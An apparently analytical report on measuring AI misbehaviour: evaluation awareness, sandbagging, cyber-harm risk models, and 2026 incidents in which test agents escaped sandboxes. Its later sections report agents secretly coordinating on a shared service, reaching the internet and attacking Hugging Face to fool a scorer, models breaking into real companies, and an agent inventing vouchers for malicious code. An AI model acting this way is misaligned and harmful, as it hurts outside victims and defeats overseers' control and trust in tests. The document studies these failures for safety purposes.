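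Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they did not generate the simulated replies with the same software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. An engineering fault is easier to correct than a change in what people ask, but the fix still has to be shown to work on another public release.

Failure rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes ChatGPT's standing instructions between releases, and people's questions vary with the season and the news. A forecast based on several months of old conversations may therefore be out of date, even if the model answers them exactly as it would after release. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

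### How many failures an audit can miss

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues calculated the highest rate at which a new kind could occur and still go unnoticed. They assumed that the auditor would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing one or more kinds above that rate, which allows a 0.5% chance for each.

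OpenAI's detection threshold is 20 failures in 700,000, or about one in 35,000 (0.00286%). A failure that occurs at this rate has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in the sample.

At a threshold of about 0.003%, a hypothetical billion replies a day could contain anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures of a kind that nobody had noticed. There could be several such kinds.

The ceiling also depends on how many examples the auditor needs to recognise a new failure. If one were enough, finding no new failure in a sample of 700,000 would lower the ceiling to about 4,300 a day, by the rule of three. If it needed 20 examples instead of ten, the ceiling would be about 48,000. The only evidence of the auditor's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

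Known failures are easier to count because a grader is looking for each one. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, such a failure could still occur up to 5,000 times daily. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for the resulting bias, much as in importance sampling.

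### Agents and outside auditors

An agent that edits files or sends messages is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because each step depends on what the last one did. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to predict, so OpenAI had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, its programming agent. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close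 to the 50% expected from guessing.

As a further check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions and got failure rates close to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so this forecast evidently did not rule out release.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak test, but an independent auditor can run it on any developer's models.

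### Models that recognise tests

A model could behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so Williams and colleagues looked for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any mentions of how it was being graded or supervised.

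| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Model mentions an alignment test | Model considers how it is graded or supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 classified nearly every purpose-built test as a test, but it apparently classified simulated conversations as tests no more often than real ones. The purpose-built tests were often identifiable from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests included some from people trying out the model and from students asking for help with schoolwork.

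Later models may be harder to fool. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, treats evaluation awareness as a threat to how well test results carry over to real use. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, and that more capable models notice made-up data and inconsistent tool responses. A model can therefore recognise a simulation, even one that starts from a real conversation, if the simulated tools make a mistake.

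A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no written sign of awareness in most of the freely downloadable models it covered, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss awareness that the model acts on but doesn't express. The figures in the last two columns of the table could therefore be too low.

### Tests that make a model look worse

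In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

Infobae reports that the real cases came from Codex records and that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. If a model ignored warnings in 10% of real cases, a test that overestimated by that much would show a failure rate of 20–47%, or two to nearly five times the real rate.

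In 57–84% of test runs, the models' reasoning included the claim that they were being tested, compared with 5–24% of real cases. When they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that expects hidden instructions presumably mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

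Harder cases might lead to both wrong guesses and failures, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment to check whether the guess caused the behaviour. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong purpose lowered it.

The comparison is limited because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones and six models are a small sample. Still, other work also suggests that the effect of awareness depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that, in a safety test, the freely available model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted them as tests of its boundaries.

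Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an extreme case from Anthropic, where researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would help if told that it would be graded and shown the grader. A test with a visible grader would greatly overstate how often this model helped terrorists in ordinary use.

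A test can also be misleading when the model doesn't know it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security system in a realistic test but will be deployed to do a different kind of security work. The model may behave naturally in both tasks and still behave differently. GPT-5.2 showed no sign of finding OpenAI's simulation suspicious, so OpenAI's error on calculator hacking seems to have been of this kind, and removing evaluation awareness would not have corrected it.

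### Tests that make a model look better

Anthropic mainly worries that models' awareness of being tested will hide misbehaviour. Its 2026 Risk Report, which Kumari summarises in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

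Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described experiments that changed a model's awareness of being tested. According to the summary of his talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. The original tests had therefore made the model look safer than it was.

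Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much this can distort a comparison between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a member of the online forum LessWrong, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the instructions by telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Fall | Break-even growth |
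|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% | 1.7 times |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% | 7.6 times |

A developer who ran only the labelled version would conclude that use could grow more than sevenfold before Fable 5.2 cheated more often in total than its predecessor. The unlabelled version suggests that use could grow only 1.7-fold. Even that figure may not apply to ordinary work, because it comes from a single task that was an unusually blatant trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

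This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test makes no significant difference. But peralice's line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly indicated what the tester wanted. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement the extra wording explains.

Anthropic has measured how often awareness of being tested affects its models, but has not published how it affects them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong member cheema examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. The model's internal signals suggest that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audited conversations, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether to raise or lower the published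 failure rates.

OpenAI argues that imperfect tests are still useful for comparing models, since an error that affects every model equally would leave their order unchanged. But Hsu and Arnesen found that the gap between test results and real use differed by 27 points between models, so one model could score 27 points below another in the test and do just as well in real use. Developers can correct for a gap once they have measured it, as OpenAI has begun to do, but they can measure it only on models that people are already using, so they have to assume that the next model's gap will be similar.

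Anthropic bases some of its tests on real internal sessions to make them more realistic, but it also wants evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as monitoring after release. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* adds that developers could keep information about tests out of the training data. OpenAI has also built tests from its agents' failures in real use. In July 2026, it reported that improving a model's performance on these tests made the model behave more safely once people were using it.

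## Estimating harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

OpenAI's simulations estimate how often ChatGPT will misbehave with ordinary users. Harm from cyberattacks depends less on ordinary users than on how many people set out to misuse a model, whom they attack, how well the victims defend themselves, and how much damage a successful attack does. Tests of a model's hacking skill don't measure these factors.

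The EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" methods of modeling such risks, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those methods are. Some researchers have nevertheless begun to turn test scores into estimates of damage in dollars. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions, but the researchers publish them, so anyone can alter an assumption and see how the estimate changes.

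### From a test score to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps.

1. Analysts choose a set of attack scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. They break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
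3. They estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline, and it comes mostly from records of past attacks.
4. They choose indicators of what AI models can do, usually benchmarks that the best models can't yet complete.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. A computer draws random values from the experts' ranges, multiplies them together and repeats this many times, which produces a range of possible annual damage.

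The product of the first two quantities is the exposure, N, which here is the number of attempted attacks rather than the number of users or queries. The other two quantities are p and h.

An attack usually has several stages, such as breaking in, gaining more privileges and spreading through the network, and it fails if any stage fails. A little help from AI at every stage can therefore raise the chance of success more than a lot of help at one stage. Suppose an attack has seven stages, each with a 70% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 77%, the whole attack succeeds 16% of the time. If AI instead makes one stage certain to succeed and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole attack succeeds only 12% of the time.

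The fifth step connects the test score to the harm. The experts look at a benchmark task and imagine a model that solves it and every easier task more than 90% of the time, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would succeed in writing a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their answers.

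Murray and colleagues tested whether their expert reviewers would catch mistakes in a baseline. They gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

### Nine kinds of attack

The same group applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

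Expert estimates take a lot of work to collect. The researchers invited 43 security specialists, and nine accepted. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each of the nine estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, gave reasons, and then made the estimates again after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts instead.

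Murray and colleagues compared Claude's estimates with the human experts' for the ransomware scenario. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's figures for the other scenarios may be too low.

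The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined model became more capable. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

The models available in October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, they lowered it. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but the fall is at least partly a product of the arithmetic. For unbounded quantities, the researchers calculate the average from the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

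average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely number of attacks is 10, the average is 20 when the range is 5 to 75, but only 10.8 when the range is 5 to 20. Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which reduced the expected damage even where its most likely value differed little from the baseline.

No single quantity explained the increase in harm across all nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

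### Attacks on a simulated network

When Murray and colleagues did their study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench. By the following summer the best models could solve about 93%, so Cybench could no longer distinguish between them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore rejected it in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and relied mainly on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses this range to test whether a model can take over a company's network in a 32-step attack.

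| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average steps are for attempts limited to 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which was limited to 10 million. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The success rates therefore apply only to a particular level of spending, and an attacker with more money might do better.

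Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Anterola and colleagues list the models that never finished as having a success rate below 5%, but a model with a true success rate of 25% would have about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

The average of 22 steps probably comes from the institute's earlier evaluation, in which Mythos Preview finished three attacks out of ten. If it came from the later one, the four failed attempts would have averaged seven steps, fewer than Opus 4.5 completed.

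OpenAI classified GPT-5.5's cyber capability as "High" and started a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the range, but Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold, so the result did not commit the company to any action under it. Anterola and colleagues propose that every company be required to strengthen a model's safeguards if the model can complete the whole attack with 100 million tokens.

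To avoid reacting to a fluke, Anterola and colleagues would apply the rule only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so this condition offers no protection. The number of attempts matters much more. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the rule 40% of the time in a test of ten attempts and more than 99% of the time in one of 100, so they are right to insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance.

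### From completed attacks to dollars

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten types of attack. For each type, they define the extra harm from AI as

extra harm = (N × p × h with AI) − (N × p × h without AI)

They add up the ten results and adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. A public release through an API counts as 1.

The baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. The estimate dates from early 2026, so it may already include some AI-assisted crime.

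Outside evidence supports the $500 billion total, but not its division among the ten types of attack. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost for each type so that the ten would add up to the total. They describe these figures, and those for AI's effects, as illustrative assumptions.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of these succeed:

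5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten types, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year, an increase of about 14% over the baseline.

The 60% comes from the six successes in ten attempts on the range, but a simulated network is a poor stand-in for the average large company. Multiplying the paper's estimates for each stage of the same kind of attack gives a success rate of only 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold gap but leave it unresolved. The lower figure is also a problem, because it would mean that attackers with AI succeed much less often than the 50% assumed for attackers without it.

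### More attacks or better ones?

The $12 billion includes only harm from the 5,000 additional attempts. The original 50,000 are still assumed to succeed half the time, as if no existing criminals used the new model. If all 55,000 attempts succeeded 60% of the time, the total would be $132 billion, and the extra harm would be $32 billion.

The table separates the two effects. The last column covers the six most common types of attack, which account for nearly all of the $67.9 billion. For these, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases the number of attempts by 10–20%.

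| What AI changes | Ransomware against large companies | Six most common types |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, same success rate | $10 billion | $55.3 billion |
| Same number of attempts, higher success rate | $20 billion | $96.5 billion |
| More attempts, with a higher success rate for the new ones only (the published calculation) | $12 billion | $67.7 billion |
| More attempts, with a higher success rate for all | $32 billion | $164.2 billion |

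In the published calculation, more than four-fifths of the extra harm comes from the increase in attempts. If AI also helps existing attackers, the higher success rate adds more harm than the additional attempts do, and the total extra harm is about 2.4 times as large. Established criminals seem unlikely to ignore a tool that helps newcomers, so the published figure is probably too low in this respect.

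The number of attempts can also grow much more than the success rate. A success rate of 100%, the maximum, would raise the $12 billion to $20 billion. If AI doubled the number of attempts instead of adding 10%, the same calculation would give $120 billion. Anterola and colleagues warn that this could happen if AI agents attack on their own at machine speed, since the number of attempts would then no longer depend on the number of criminals. However, harm would probably grow more slowly than attempts, because only so many companies could lose $4 million in an attack, and many would improve their defences.

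### What a better test would settle

Suppose the UK institute ran Mythos Preview on the range 100 times and it succeeded 60 times. The plausible values for its success rate would narrow from 26–88% to about 50–70%. In the published calculation, the estimate of total extra harm would then narrow from $58–76 billion to $65–71 billion.

This would be a real improvement, but the uncertainty in the baseline is far larger, and testing AI models cannot reduce it. The extra harm is $13.6 billion if the baseline is $100 billion, and $135.8 billion if it is $1 trillion.

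The cyber range is also relevant to only two of the ten types of attack, which together contribute $18 billion. For a model that never completes the range, the calculation still gives $49.9 billion of extra harm, nearly all from phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware attacks on small businesses. The assumptions about AI's effect on these crimes do not depend on any test result. A test of how well models deceive people might therefore be more useful than a better cyber range, but Murray and colleagues lacked a suitable benchmark for this kind of deception.

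A more accurate test of hacking skill doesn't show how many people will decide to become attackers. Data on this are scarce even for the past, because criminals rarely publish their failures and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

It also doesn't show how much AI will help defenders. A model that helps criminals find flaws can also help companies find and fix them. Anterola and colleagues leave this out of their main estimate, then test how much it could matter for the common attacks. If defensive AI prevented half of the extra harm from these attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that extra harm, the total would be about $18 billion.

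Even this calculation assumes that defensive AI prevents only the crimes that AI makes possible. If it also prevented 14% of the existing $500 billion in damage, that alone would offset the extra $67.9 billion, leaving no net harm from AI. Murray and colleagues also leave defence out of their models, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be right for the first months after a release and wrong later, but neither calculation accounts for change over time.

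Severity is uncertain as well. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the cost of a successful attack, and that it gives almost no help with the worst ones. In their baseline, there are 12 attempts a year to compromise systems on a national scale. One in ten succeeds and does $10 billion of damage. AI adds 2% more attempts, of which only one in 1,000 succeeds, so it would cause one extra successful attack about every 4,200 years. If the new attempts succeeded as often as the old ones, the interval would be 42 years. We can't tell from the range results which success rate is closer to the truth, because the range simulates an attack on one company.

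Murray and colleagues note that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few rare events cause most of the damage, because it relies on experts' estimates of average values. They recommend modelling those events separately.

The estimates would also be hard to check against real crime figures. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, about 3.3% of the $500 billion estimate, though the two figures cover different places and kinds of loss. As with counts of AI incidents, a 14% rise in reported losses could mean that damage grew, or only that the share reported rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. Murray and colleagues would rather test their predictions in controlled studies that compare people who use AI with people who don't. Such studies could check the success rates, but not the number of attackers.

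### Who gets access

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities, because people still find ways around the safeguards of leading models. They suggest adding a factor for how easily attackers can get access. Anterola and colleagues do this with their release multiplier. The table shows its values and the extra annual harm they imply for a model at the level of Mythos Preview.

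| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download it) | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for approved users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier is the product of four fractions, plus a fifth term for leaks. The fractions describe how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it and how often the developer fails to notice them. The multiplier for approved users is lowest for amateurs, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 90 times as high for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

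Open weights get a higher multiplier than a public API because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into their own attack software. But the factor of two is a guess. It is also the same for every kind of attacker, although an amateur may find it harder to run a large model than to sign up for an API.

All the values in the table's middle column are assumptions. Measuring them would require data on how often impostors pass identity checks, users get past a model's refusals, and criminals steal accounts or the model itself. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the values as targets for an audit and make strong claims only about unrestricted public access.

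They use $1 billion a year as a reference point, taken from California's definition of a catastrophe, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with a public API. With the multipliers for approved users, estimated harm stays well below $1 billion, even with the highest baseline. If existing attackers use AI too, exposure would have to fall to 0.6%. The estimate for approved users then rises to about $0.8 billion, and with the highest baseline it exceeds $1 billion. Whether restricted access is safe enough by this standard therefore depends partly on whether existing attackers are assumed to use AI, which is unrelated to the safeguards.

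### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reserves its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for models that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level. It gave the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

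OpenAI thus responded to a measured hazard by limiting exposure. The model kept its abilities, but far fewer people could use them.

Astra combines two of Anterola and colleagues' release conditions. Testers have restricted access to the full version, and everyone else has a public version with safeguards. If a model like Mythos Preview were released this way, by the table's estimates, it would cause $0.3 billion of extra harm a year through the restricted version and $39.3 billion through the public one. More than 99% of that harm would come from people who got past the public version's refusals. Astra is a different model, and its refusals may be much more reliable than those assumed in the table, but the comparison shows why carefully vetting a few testers isn't enough.

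No one knows how much harm the limits have prevented. A lack of known attacks using Astra would not answer the question, because investigators often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used. A useful estimate would need the data on impostors, refusals and stolen accounts that Anterola and colleagues lacked two months before Astra's release.

Any benefit also shrinks as freely available models catch up. By the paper's estimate, restricting a model like Mythos Preview to approved users instead of offering it through a public API avoids about $5.6 billion of harm a month. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared six months later, the restriction would have avoided about $34 billion. After that it would prevent little further harm, because attackers could download the open-weight model. The delay could still be valuable if companies used it to find and fix their security flaws.

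Attackers can already use GLM 5.3 instead of Astra for some tasks. This open-weight model built cheap attacks on Firefox from published security fixes. Finding a flaw that nobody knows about is usually harder, and that experiment didn't show that GLM 5.3 could do it. Limits on Astra may therefore still keep most criminals from finding new flaws, while doing little to stop attacks on flaws that are already public. Installing fixes faster would help more against those attacks, whichever model the attacker uses.

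GPT-6 Cyber, another restricted OpenAI model, found flaws in Firefox during testing, an example of what defenders can gain from limited access. Once Firefox's developers fix a flaw and users install the fix, a later open-weight model can't exploit it.

Keeping a model inside the company is less safe than the last row of the table suggests. Anterola and colleagues' figure for internal use covers misuse by employees, break-ins and theft of the model, but it leaves out AI agents that attack outside systems during the developer's own tests, as some did in 2026.

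## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that AI agents had attacked outsiders' computers during tests. Even when a developer doesn't release a model, its staff use it on their own projects, and its testers may start tens of thousands of copies in a few days. Each of these runs counts as exposure, even though no customer takes part.

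### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent tries to break into a piece of practice software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another in a software service they shared. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

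OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. None of this could raise their scores, because most already had the answer they needed and OpenAI's scorer didn't make the extra check they were trying to get past.

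Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The hazard rate therefore depended heavily on the choice of tasks, and the same agents would probably have caused much less trouble in an evaluation they could complete.

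OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this activity was. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but the agents built a new one after the evaluations restarted.

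OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents involving six runs and three organisations. Claude's task was to break into fictional companies, and it was told it had no internet access. The test machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests.

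In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional company in the test, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern mildly encouraging, though three models in three different situations are very little evidence of a trend.

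AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

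### Failures per run

The table gives the share of runs in which an agent acted against outsiders. The intervals treat every run as independent.

| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4–15%) |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10–36%) |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.1–15%) |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |
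| Anthropic, July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% (0.002–0.009%) |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates can't be directly compared to judge how dangerous the tests were. AISI gave all its agents internet access and counted unsuccessful attempts. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total includes runs in which Claude might have reached the internet but had no reason to try.

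Anthropic's later work shows that the incident rate depends heavily on which activity is counted. Its first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The lower rate covers a much broader mix of activity, most of which gave Claude no chance to attack anyone.

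The search may also have missed some incidents. It found all four known cases again, which is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all incidents would do the same 6% of the time. Victims can't be relied on to report any incidents it missed, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI found these cases by searching its past records, so the count grew because a larger share of cases was detected, and the increase isn't evidence that agents became more dangerous in the autumn. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but calculating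 an upper limit on the hazard rate from that result would require the number of runs scanned.

### Why the rates do not carry over to public use

AISI gave its agents a hard hacking task, an open internet connection and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. Few customers use a model under similar conditions, so AISI's 8.2% is not the chance that a customer's agent will attack someone.

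After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, but this is a judgement about past cases, not a measured rate.

Dividing AISI's 8.2% by 100 would still not give a rate for public use. OpenAI's factor comes from a different test, and it doesn't measure how often customers give agents tasks that might lead them to break into other systems. Even if the attack rate fell a hundredfold, public use would produce more attacks than the tests did if customers gave protected agents more than 100 times as many comparable tasks as the testers gave unprotected ones.

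Each setting needs its own three factors, and expected harm is the sum:

H = (N × p × h in testing) + (N × p × h in internal use) + (N × p × h in public use)

A good safety record among customers therefore doesn't show that internal use is safe. OpenAI did not extend its strongest protections to all its internal evaluations. Incidents inside a company can also be more severe, because agents there run close to valuable systems. In the days after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters.

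### Agents that fail together

Suppose each of n agents has the same probability p of joining an attack. On average np of them will join, whether or not they act independently. Correlation changes how far the number can stray from that average. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, where 0 means that they act independently and 1 that they all do the same thing, the variance of the number that join is

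np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent agents. Dividing n by the part inside them gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent agents that would provide an equally precise estimate of p:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

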